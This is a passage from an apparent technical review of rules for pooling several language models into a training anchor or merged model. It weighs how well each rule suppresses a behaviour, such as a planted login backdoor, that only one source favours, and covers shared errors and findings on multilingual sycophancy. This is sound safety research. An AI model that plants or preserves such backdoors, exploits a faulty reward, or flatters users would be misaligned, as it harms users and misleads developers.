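Weights can instead vary by topic. Since every prompt has its own anchor, a developer can choose different weights for different prompts and keep each rule's formal properties, provided that the weights do not depend on the response. Test results can guide this choice. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models on culturally specific prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Qwen's responses were unsafe 49.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 20.7%, so a developer could give Qwen a lower weight on prompts in those languages. A developer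 can also learn the weights from data during training, but neither approach helps with a topic that nobody has tested.

*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) geometrically pools the predictions of a teacher model, which is given the correct answer, and a student model, which is not. At each token, the student's weight rises, up to a limit, as the two predictions diverge, so the pool weakens whatever only the teacher favours. This raised accuracy on science questions by up to 4.2%. But Li and colleagues have a reason to distrust what only the teacher favours, because they know that it has access to the answer. A developer pooling three separately trained models usually doesn't know why one of them differs from the others.

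The third remedy is to restore the behaviour through the reward. An advantage of 4.4 nats multiplies the odds of the honest admission by 85, but it does the same for any response that the reward model scores as one. Suppose the reward model gives an evasive non-answer the same score as an honest admission, and the non-answer has an anchor probability of 0.1%. Under the geometric anchor, raising honest admissions to about half the output also raises the non-answer to about 4%. Under the linear anchor, the odds of an honest admission need only a fourfold increase, so the non-answer reaches 0.25%.

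A behaviour also has to appear in the sampled responses before training can reward it. If training starts from source 2 and draws 16 responses to the prompt, the chance that at least one is an honest admission is 1.6%, whatever the anchor. Starting from source 1 avoids this problem, but a reward for honesty is still needed to maintain the behaviour. Without one, training with a geometric anchor would gradually reduce the rate of honest admissions from 60% to 1.2%.

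Demonstrations may be a better way to reintroduce a rare behaviour. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on about a thousand examples that included one chosen metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, such as time to a river, 48% to 92% of the model's later metaphors used it too. For the model's sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1% to 12%, and the model did not learn comparisons to food, which it never made on its own. But five to seven copies of a food metaphor for time were enough to teach it. If refusals and admissions behave like metaphors, restoring a rare one would take more examples than reinforcing a common one, but still very few.

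### How often flaws are really lone

The case for consensus rules assumes that a flaw in one source model is usually absent from the others. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) provide a direct test of this assumption in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious, to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and had another model judge the responses. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model, 18 from all seven, and 43 from all three Gemma models but no others.

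Mishra and colleagues take this to mean that harmful output is often specific to one model, and 31% of the 509 prompts did draw a harmful response from only one. But if the models had failed independently at the same average rate, that share would have been about 80%, even assuming that only the malicious prompts could cause a failure. Only about one in ten of the seven models' 1,535 harmful responses came on a prompt where no other model failed. And since each model answered each prompt only once, some of the models that passed would probably have failed on another try.

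Choosing models from different families does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activations. With one method of reading them, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. With a second method, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within a family (8.4%).

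The rate of shared errors depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between the models' errors. Two models that each accept 20% of false statements would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% at 0.36. Among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the shared rate ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer may therefore gain more from a safer source than from a less familiar one.

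Adding more sources has a limited effect too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine together carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models would never bring the total above 2.6. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, which suggests that adjusting a pool's weights may do little to fix shared flaws.

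Even these correlations may understate how often every source fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, when their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The number of problems is small, and a mistake in the answer key would have the same effect as a shared error. Still, a developer who checks sources only in pairs could miss a flaw they all share. Leaked answers do not explain the correlation among the three forecasting models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.78 on the 414 questions without signs of leakage, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

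Most of these studies measure factual errors, but many models also share some alignment flaws. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) found that every model it tested agreed with users more readily in languages with little training data, including on dangerous topics. In languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models went along with more than 70% of prompts on safety-critical topics. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes models' silent departures from their assigned task to alignment training itself. Its measure of the problem was larger for safety topics than for capability topics in 20 of 22 models. If all but one of the source models are sycophantic in Khmer, honest disagreement is the behaviour that only one source favours in that language.

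Shared training data is one plausible cause. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that different models' answers to open-ended questions had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, and warned that groups of models may lack real diversity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that express different ideas exceed the study's main threshold for similarity. But pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all of the similarity. Fortier and colleagues trace the similarity to the first stage of training, on large collections of text. They taught a model only the format of a metaphor, with no examples about time, and it still wrote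 that time is a river. If flaws arise in the same way, separate safety training at different companies will not make their models independent.

### Two copies of one model

Some sources are so alike that they amount to the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87% of such questions, and they have no publicly stated connection. A developer could easily pool two such models and mistake them for separate sources.

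The next table uses the three original sources plus a fourth, an exact copy of either source 1 or source 2. All four have equal weights, and each figure is the probability of b.

| Rule | Three sources | Source 1 included twice | Source 2 included twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.1% | 30.1% | 15.1% |
| Geometric | 1.16% | 3.81% | 0.63% |
| Harmonic | 0.23% | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
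| Median, rescaled | 0.12% | 33.4% | 0.11% |

For the first three rules, adding a second copy of a model has the same effect as giving that model half of the total weight. The minimum does not change, because repeating a number leaves the lowest one the same. So if one safe source is enough for a guarantee, copies of an unsafe source do not weaken that guarantee.

The median goes from the most cautious rule in the table to the most permissive. With four sources, two of which strongly favour b, the median falls halfway between the high values and the low ones. With only three sources, two of them copies of source 1, the median of any response is source 1's own probability, so the pool is identical to source 1 and produces the backdoor 60% of the time. The median protects against unsafe sources only if most sources are safe, and each copy of an unsafe model counts as a separate source. Consensus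 sampling has the same weakness if the developer assumes that two of the three are safe.

When b is the honest admission, adding a second copy of a model that lacks it further reduces the geometric pool's rate of honesty by almost half, from 1.16% to 0.63%, although the copy adds no new evidence against the admission.

A developer who recognises exact copies can divide one model's weight among them, which restores the original linear, geometric and harmonic pools. The median needs a weighted version to do the same. Exact copies are easy to recognise for anyone who can compute the sources' probabilities, because they give every response the same probability. Partial copies are harder to recognise. In the larger of the two benchmark collections in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a shared architecture raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by 7.6 percentage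 points, and a shared developer raised it by 6.6. Two models that started from the same base may write differently and still have the same backdoor, so low overlap on ordinary prompts does not prove that they would fail separately.

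## What experiments with pooled models have found

Apart from the tests of consensus sampling and copyright protection, experiments on pooled language models have mostly measured task performance, such as how often a pool solves a mathematics problem or ranks two answers the way people do. These results are only indirect evidence about alignment, because a rule that makes shared correct answers more likely can also make shared unsafe answers more likely.

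### Pooling at generation

Chan and colleagues compared pooling rules by sampling from the pools directly, without training a new model. In their main experiments, each pool had two sources, either two models with the same prompt or one model with two prompts. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The five tasks were writing database queries, solving grade-school math problems, sorting words alphabetically, answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and writing documents in a required format. The rules were the minimum, geometric, linear and maximum pools, with the minimum and maximum at opposite ends of the power-mean family.

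Pooling usually beat the better of the two sources, with multiple-choice questions as the main exception. The minimum did best overall, and the geometric pool also did better than averaging. Earlier methods that average next-token probabilities fell below the mean accuracy of the two sources. However, Chan and colleagues tested these methods on sources of very different accuracy, where these methods were already known to be weak.

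The linear pool had no chance of beating its best source on this measure. Chan and colleagues score a pool by the total probability it gives to the set $C$ of correct answers. For the linear pool $m$, this is

$$m(C)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(C)\;\le\;\max_k P_k(C).$$

The same arithmetic limits how much linear pooling can reduce the probability of a set $U$ of unsafe responses. A weighted average is never below the smallest value in it, so the linear pool is never safer than its safest source. Two sources with unsafe rates of 0.1% and 3% give an equal-weight linear pool a rate of 1.55%, about 15 times that of the safer source. A developer who knows which source is safest would get a lower unsafe rate by using it alone. The linear pool makes sense for a developer who doesn't know which source is safest, or who also wants the other sources' capabilities.

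This way of scoring also favours rules that concentrate probability. Suppose two sources each give the correct answer to a question a probability of 40%. Source 1 gives one wrong answer 59% and another 1%, and source 2 reverses these. The correct answer then gets 40% under the linear pool, 72% under the geometric pool and 95% under the rescaled minimum. It is the most likely answer under all three, since the linear pool gives each wrong answer only 30%. Scoring only the most likely answer would therefore show no difference between the rules, and each would be right even though both sources preferred a wrong answer.

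Consensus rules did well on these tasks because models tend to agree on correct answers and make different mistakes. Models may not agree on safe responses in this way, and in the A/B/U example the same rules made the unsafe response more likely.

For the minimum and geometric pools, accuracy was mostly higher when the method more closely approximated pooling whole responses rather than individual tokens. Pooling whole responses gives less weight to openings after which the sources would diverge, which seems to have helped on these tasks. Models that continue a calculation differently may well disagree about the answer, whereas with advice they may differ only in style.

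Chan and colleagues suggest that pooling helps most when both sources do moderately well on the same question, and helps little when one source already succeeds or both fail.

### Several references in preference training

Training experiments have mostly used DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Le and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which has one reference model, with MRPO, which uses a clipped harmonic pool as its reference. They used six preference datasets, three small and three large. One series of runs started from Llama-2-7B with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B as the second reference, and another swapped the two models' roles.

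MRPO was more accurate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.5 percentage points. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the method scores the preferred response higher. Many of the individual gains are uncertain, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure. Le and colleagues call a result different from the others when the effect size is at least 0.5, but with five runs per method, two identical methods would differ by that much about 45% of the time.

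Le and colleagues also tested a geometric anchor in reinforcement learning. They used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train a model on a learned reward minus weighted reverse penalties toward both references. These penalties add up to a penalty toward the geometric pool. This did worse than ordinary DPO in all six comparisons on the small data sets, with 71.7% against 98.7% in the worst case. They attribute this to the instability of reinforcement learning, but they report no PPO run with a single reference, so the results don't separate the effect of the anchor from that of the algorithm.

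The published paper does not define its "Mean Ref" baseline, which might otherwise have provided a comparison between harmonic and linear anchors. On the hardest small data set, Mean Ref scores 45.6% and 51.3%, the same scores that an earlier version of the paper gives for a different baseline, a weighted sum of separate DPO losses.

The closest measure of alignment in these experiments is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common falsehoods. Le and colleagues trained three models, each with all three original models as references. The table gives the scores.

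| Model in training | Its original score | Original scores of the other references | After DPO | After MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.8 | 44.5 and 53.6 | 39.5 | 45.3 |
| Mistral | 44.5 | 37.8 and 53.6 | 53.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen | 53.6 | 37.8 and 44.5 | 54.8 | 54.9 |

Llama, whose two extra reference models were both more truthful, gained 5.8 points over DPO. Mistral, with one more truthful and one less truthful extra reference, lost 1.9. Both results fit the idea that a pooled reference passes on the traits of its source models. Qwen's result fits less well, because its score hardly changed even though both of its extra references were less truthful. Three comparisons are too few to confirm or rule out this idea.

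GPT-4o also compared responses to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred MRPO's response 45.0% of the time and DPO's 31.3%. But Le and colleagues asked it to choose the more helpful response, and that criterion may favor answers that comply with harmful requests.

#### What the clipping did

All these gains depended on keeping the extra references close to the starting model. Le and colleagues varied the limit on how far they could differ from it, using the hardest small data set and Llama as the starting model. With Mistral as the second reference, accuracy was 61% under the best limit, compared with 54% for DPO. Without any limit, accuracy fell to 45%, which is worse than guessing, and the training loss sometimes became infinite. The two models' log-probabilities for the same response could differ by hundreds of nats, and a harmonic pool stays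 close to the lowest probability.

When the second reference was another version of Llama, training stayed stable without clipping, but the best accuracy was only 56%. The less similar model therefore improved accuracy more, but it made training unstable without clipping. This is a drawback for a developer who wants one cautious source to veto dangerous answers, because the version of MRPO that trained well had lost much of the harmonic pool's caution.

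### One reference against seven

Wu and Echarghaoui reached a less favourable conclusion in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven reference models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters each. They used data from UltraFeedback, which is a general collection of preferences, and from SafeRLHF, which was built for safety training.

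On SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO beat every method that combined the seven references when it used any one of six of them. The weak reference was Phi-3-Medium, the largest of the seven. The result was the same on UltraFeedback, except that one combining method was slightly ahead on average, by a margin within the range of chance. The six good references included the small model's own original version, so the extra models added no benefit over ordinary DPO.

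The conflict with Le and colleagues may arise partly because the two groups measure accuracy differently. Le and colleagues score a response by how far its log-probability has moved from the reference's. Wu and Echarghaoui use the trained model's own log-probability, divided by the response's length. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a preferred response from −100 to −95 and leaves a rejected response of the same length at −90. The model ranks the pair correctly on Le and colleagues' measure and wrongly on Wu and Echarghaoui's. Under MRPO, Le and colleagues' measure includes the pooled reference, so the scoring could account for part of the difference between MRPO and DPO.

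Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that a reference model mainly keeps the output grammatical and coherent, and that the trained model learns mostly from the preference data. If that were generally true, the choice of pooling rule would hardly matter. But their experiment was a weak test of the reference model's influence. Each run used 5,000 preference pairs once, in batches of 25 or 50, so it made only 200 or 100 updates. The reference models were also similar in quality, and none was deliberately misaligned.

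DPO limits what either group could have found, because it uses the anchor's probabilities only to compute the log-odds between the two responses in each training pair. Where all the references give a pair the same odds, pooling them has no effect on that pair. In the Mixtral experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning produced a strategy of staying silent that was not in the data. A comparison based on DPO can't show whether a cautious anchor would prevent a model from learning such a strategy.

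SafeRLHF brings the test closer to safety, but it still measures how well a model ranks two given responses. A model that ranks the safe response first in every pair can still write a harmful response of its own once in a thousand times.

### Learning the weights

A pool of seven models also needs seven weights. Le and colleagues set them separately for each training pair, giving more weight to references that distinguish sharply between the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$:

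$$w_k\;\propto\;\big|\log p_k(y^+\mid x)-\log p_k(y^-\mid x)\big|.$$

Wu and Echarghaoui object that this method computes the weights from the same labelled pair the model then trains on, which encourages overfitting. Taking the absolute value hides which response people preferred, but it also gives a source as much weight for being confidently wrong as for being confidently right. If two references favour the preferred response by 10 nats each and a third favours the rejected one by 30, the third gets 60% of the weight. The weights also change with the pair, so each prompt no longer has a single anchor distribution.

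Wu and Echarghaoui tried four alternatives:

- Confidence on held-out data uses the average gap between the two log-probabilities, per token, on pairs set aside from training.
- Accuracy on held-out data weights each reference by how often it ranks the preferred response higher.
- A sliding window recalculates confidence from the previous batch of training pairs.
- Thompson sampling uses one reference at a time. It keeps a record of how often training with each reference improved accuracy, and chooses at random in a way that favours the more successful ones while still trying the others.

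All four beat the original weighting on SafeRLHF. The original weighting and the sliding window failed on UltraFeedback because the calculations stopped producing valid numbers within the first few batches. Wu and Echarghaoui suspect the longer responses caused this, which would fit the harmonic pool's sensitivity to very low probabilities.

Weighting by confidence gave most of the influence to Phi-3-Medium, which was the most confident reference and often wrong. A source trained hard to prefer harmful answers could gain most of the influence in the same way. Thompson sampling had trouble because measured accuracy did not change after a single update in 30% to 40% of batches or more, which left the method little to learn from.

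Weighting the references by accuracy worked best, but accuracy only weakly predicted which model would make a good reference. The correlation between a reference's own accuracy and the accuracy of the model trained with it was 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback. The harmonic pool had no advantage over simpler combinations. Summing a separate DPO loss for each reference did as well as MRPO or better in nearly every case, the reverse of what Le and colleagues had found.

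The exact geometric solution has had even less testing with many reference models. Wu and Echarghaoui point out that the experiments published with it used only two, so its stability with more is unknown.

### Distillation from several teachers

Mathematically, distillation is training toward an anchor with the reward set to zero, and the teachers' pooled distribution is the target.

*AVSD*, which used one model as three teachers, is a rare case where geometric and linear targets were built from the same sources. The geometric target did better by only 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to rank the two rules. *DemoPSD* also used a geometric target, but its gains are over other training methods, so they don't show how much the pooling rule contributed.

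Both experiments measured whether the student got better at problems with known answers. They used teachers derived from one model, which probably overlap much more than models from different companies do. Neither experiment used a reward, so nothing pushed the student toward responses that the pool made unlikely. The experiments therefore hardly tested the penalty for such responses, which is where the rules differ most.

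### Averaging parameters

Developers can also combine models by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of their output probabilities. This produces a single model, which takes less computation to use because a developer can score a response once instead of once for every source model.

*SALSA* (2024) uses such a merged model as the anchor. It averages the parameters of two separately fine-tuned models, then trains with a penalty for departing from the average. In tests with Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, this consistently beat ordinary PPO on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback. These benchmarks measure the general quality of responses, so a higher score does not show that the model is safer. *SALSA* also allows the trained model to move further from its reference in KL divergence. That may help it find better responses, but a developer who relies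 on the anchor to keep unsafe behaviour rare would need to check whether the extra distance makes it more common.

#### How merging relates to pooling

When the source models are close together, averaging parameters is nearly the same as averaging logits. Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters of source $k$, let $\bar\theta=\sum_k w_k\theta_k$ be their average, and let $z_\theta(s)$ be the logits that a model with parameters $\theta$ computes after the text $s$. Expanding around $\bar\theta$ gives

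$$\sum_k w_k\,z_{\theta_k}(s)=z_{\bar\theta}(s)+\sum_k w_k\,J\,(\theta_k-\bar\theta)+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the logits at $\bar\theta$. The middle term is zero, because the weighted deviations from an average cancel. The remaining terms depend on the squares of the deviations and higher powers, so halving every model's distance from the average cuts the error to about a quarter. A merge of models that have moved only slightly from a common starting point therefore behaves like the token-level geometric pool and shares its weaknesses.

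The connection between merging and pooling no longer holds if the models' parameters are far apart. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another returns the input unchanged whether the parameters are 1 and 1 or −1 and −1. Averaging these two sets of parameters gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always returns zero. Its output differs from that of the original networks even though they compute the same function, which violates unanimity, the weakest of the axioms. Merging is therefore not a pooling rule in the sense of the earlier sections, because the result depends on how the models compute their probabilities as well as on the probabilities themselves. It also requires models with the same architecture.

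#### Merging and safety

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several attempts to make merging safer. TIES-Merging keeps the dominant direction of change when the models have changed a parameter in different directions. DARE randomly drops some of the changes before merging, which may reduce the spread of misaligned behaviour. Other methods merge parameters to restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened, or to remove unsafe knowledge.

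Following the dominant direction is useful if most of the models are sound and only one is flawed. As with the median, the protection disappears when several models share the flaw. Following the dominant direction could also remove a good behaviour that only one model has learned, and the parameters don't show whether a change is good or bad.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured what happens to safety when one of two merged models lacks safety training. It merged the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B each with its own base model, in proportions from 10% to 90%. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, safety scores fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score of roughly 43% to 60%. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, scores barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

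The ToxiGen result is direct evidence that merging can weaken a good behaviour that only one source model has. The flat WMDP scores offer limited reassurance, because WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, while instruction tuning mainly changes whether a model discloses it. A merged model could stop refusing dangerous requests without any change in its WMDP score.

The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. That would be true of a linear pool of whole responses, as long as the instruction-tuned model is the safer of the two, but merging parameters doesn't guarantee it. Even the token-level geometric pool, which merging approximates, can give an unsafe response more probability than either source model does. A merged model might also follow instructions better than the base model and refuse less often than the tuned one, which could make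 it more useful than either to someone with bad intentions.

The experiment also did not test a deliberately misaligned model. A base model has not learned to refuse, but nobody has planted a backdoor in it or trained it to deceive. The experiment therefore does not show how much of a deliberately introduced harmful behaviour would survive a merge with several sound models. If the merge acted like a geometric pool, a backdoor present in only one model would fade as readily as a refusal present in only one model. But a backdoor that required large changes to the parameters could take the models outside the range where merging approximates geometric pooling.

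### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how changing only the rule that pools the anchor affects the number of unsafe responses, with the sources, the reward and the permitted KL divergence held fixed. Chan and colleagues changed only the rule, but they trained no models and measured accuracy, not unsafe responses. *AVSD* trained on geometric and linear targets from the same teachers, but used no reward that a model could exploit. Le and colleagues used a reward in one of their baselines, but changed the training algorithm along with the anchor.

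Such an experiment need not be large. In the login-function example, with one corrupted source and two sound ones, suppose a faulty reward favours the backdoor by $\gamma r=4.4$. The ideal trained model then writes the backdoor 95% of the time under the linear anchor, 49% under the geometric anchor, 16% under the harmonic, 17% under the rescaled minimum and 9% under the median. A few hundred responses per anchor would be enough to tell most of these apart, if real training came anywhere near the ideal. Rarer failures would need far more. Distinguishing an unsafe rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with reasonable confidence takes about 24,000 responses per anchor.

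The KL budget has to be set carefully, because a given cap permits different models under different anchors. In the same example, a cap of 1 nat would allow an exact copy of the corrupted source under the linear anchor but not under the geometric one. A restrictive anchor may also block harmless improvements, and a model that had learned very little could look safe for that reason alone. The experiment would therefore have to measure helpfulness too, and compare rates of unsafe behaviour between models that are about equally helpful. It would also need a second version in which the behaviour that only one source favours is an honest admission or a justified refusal.
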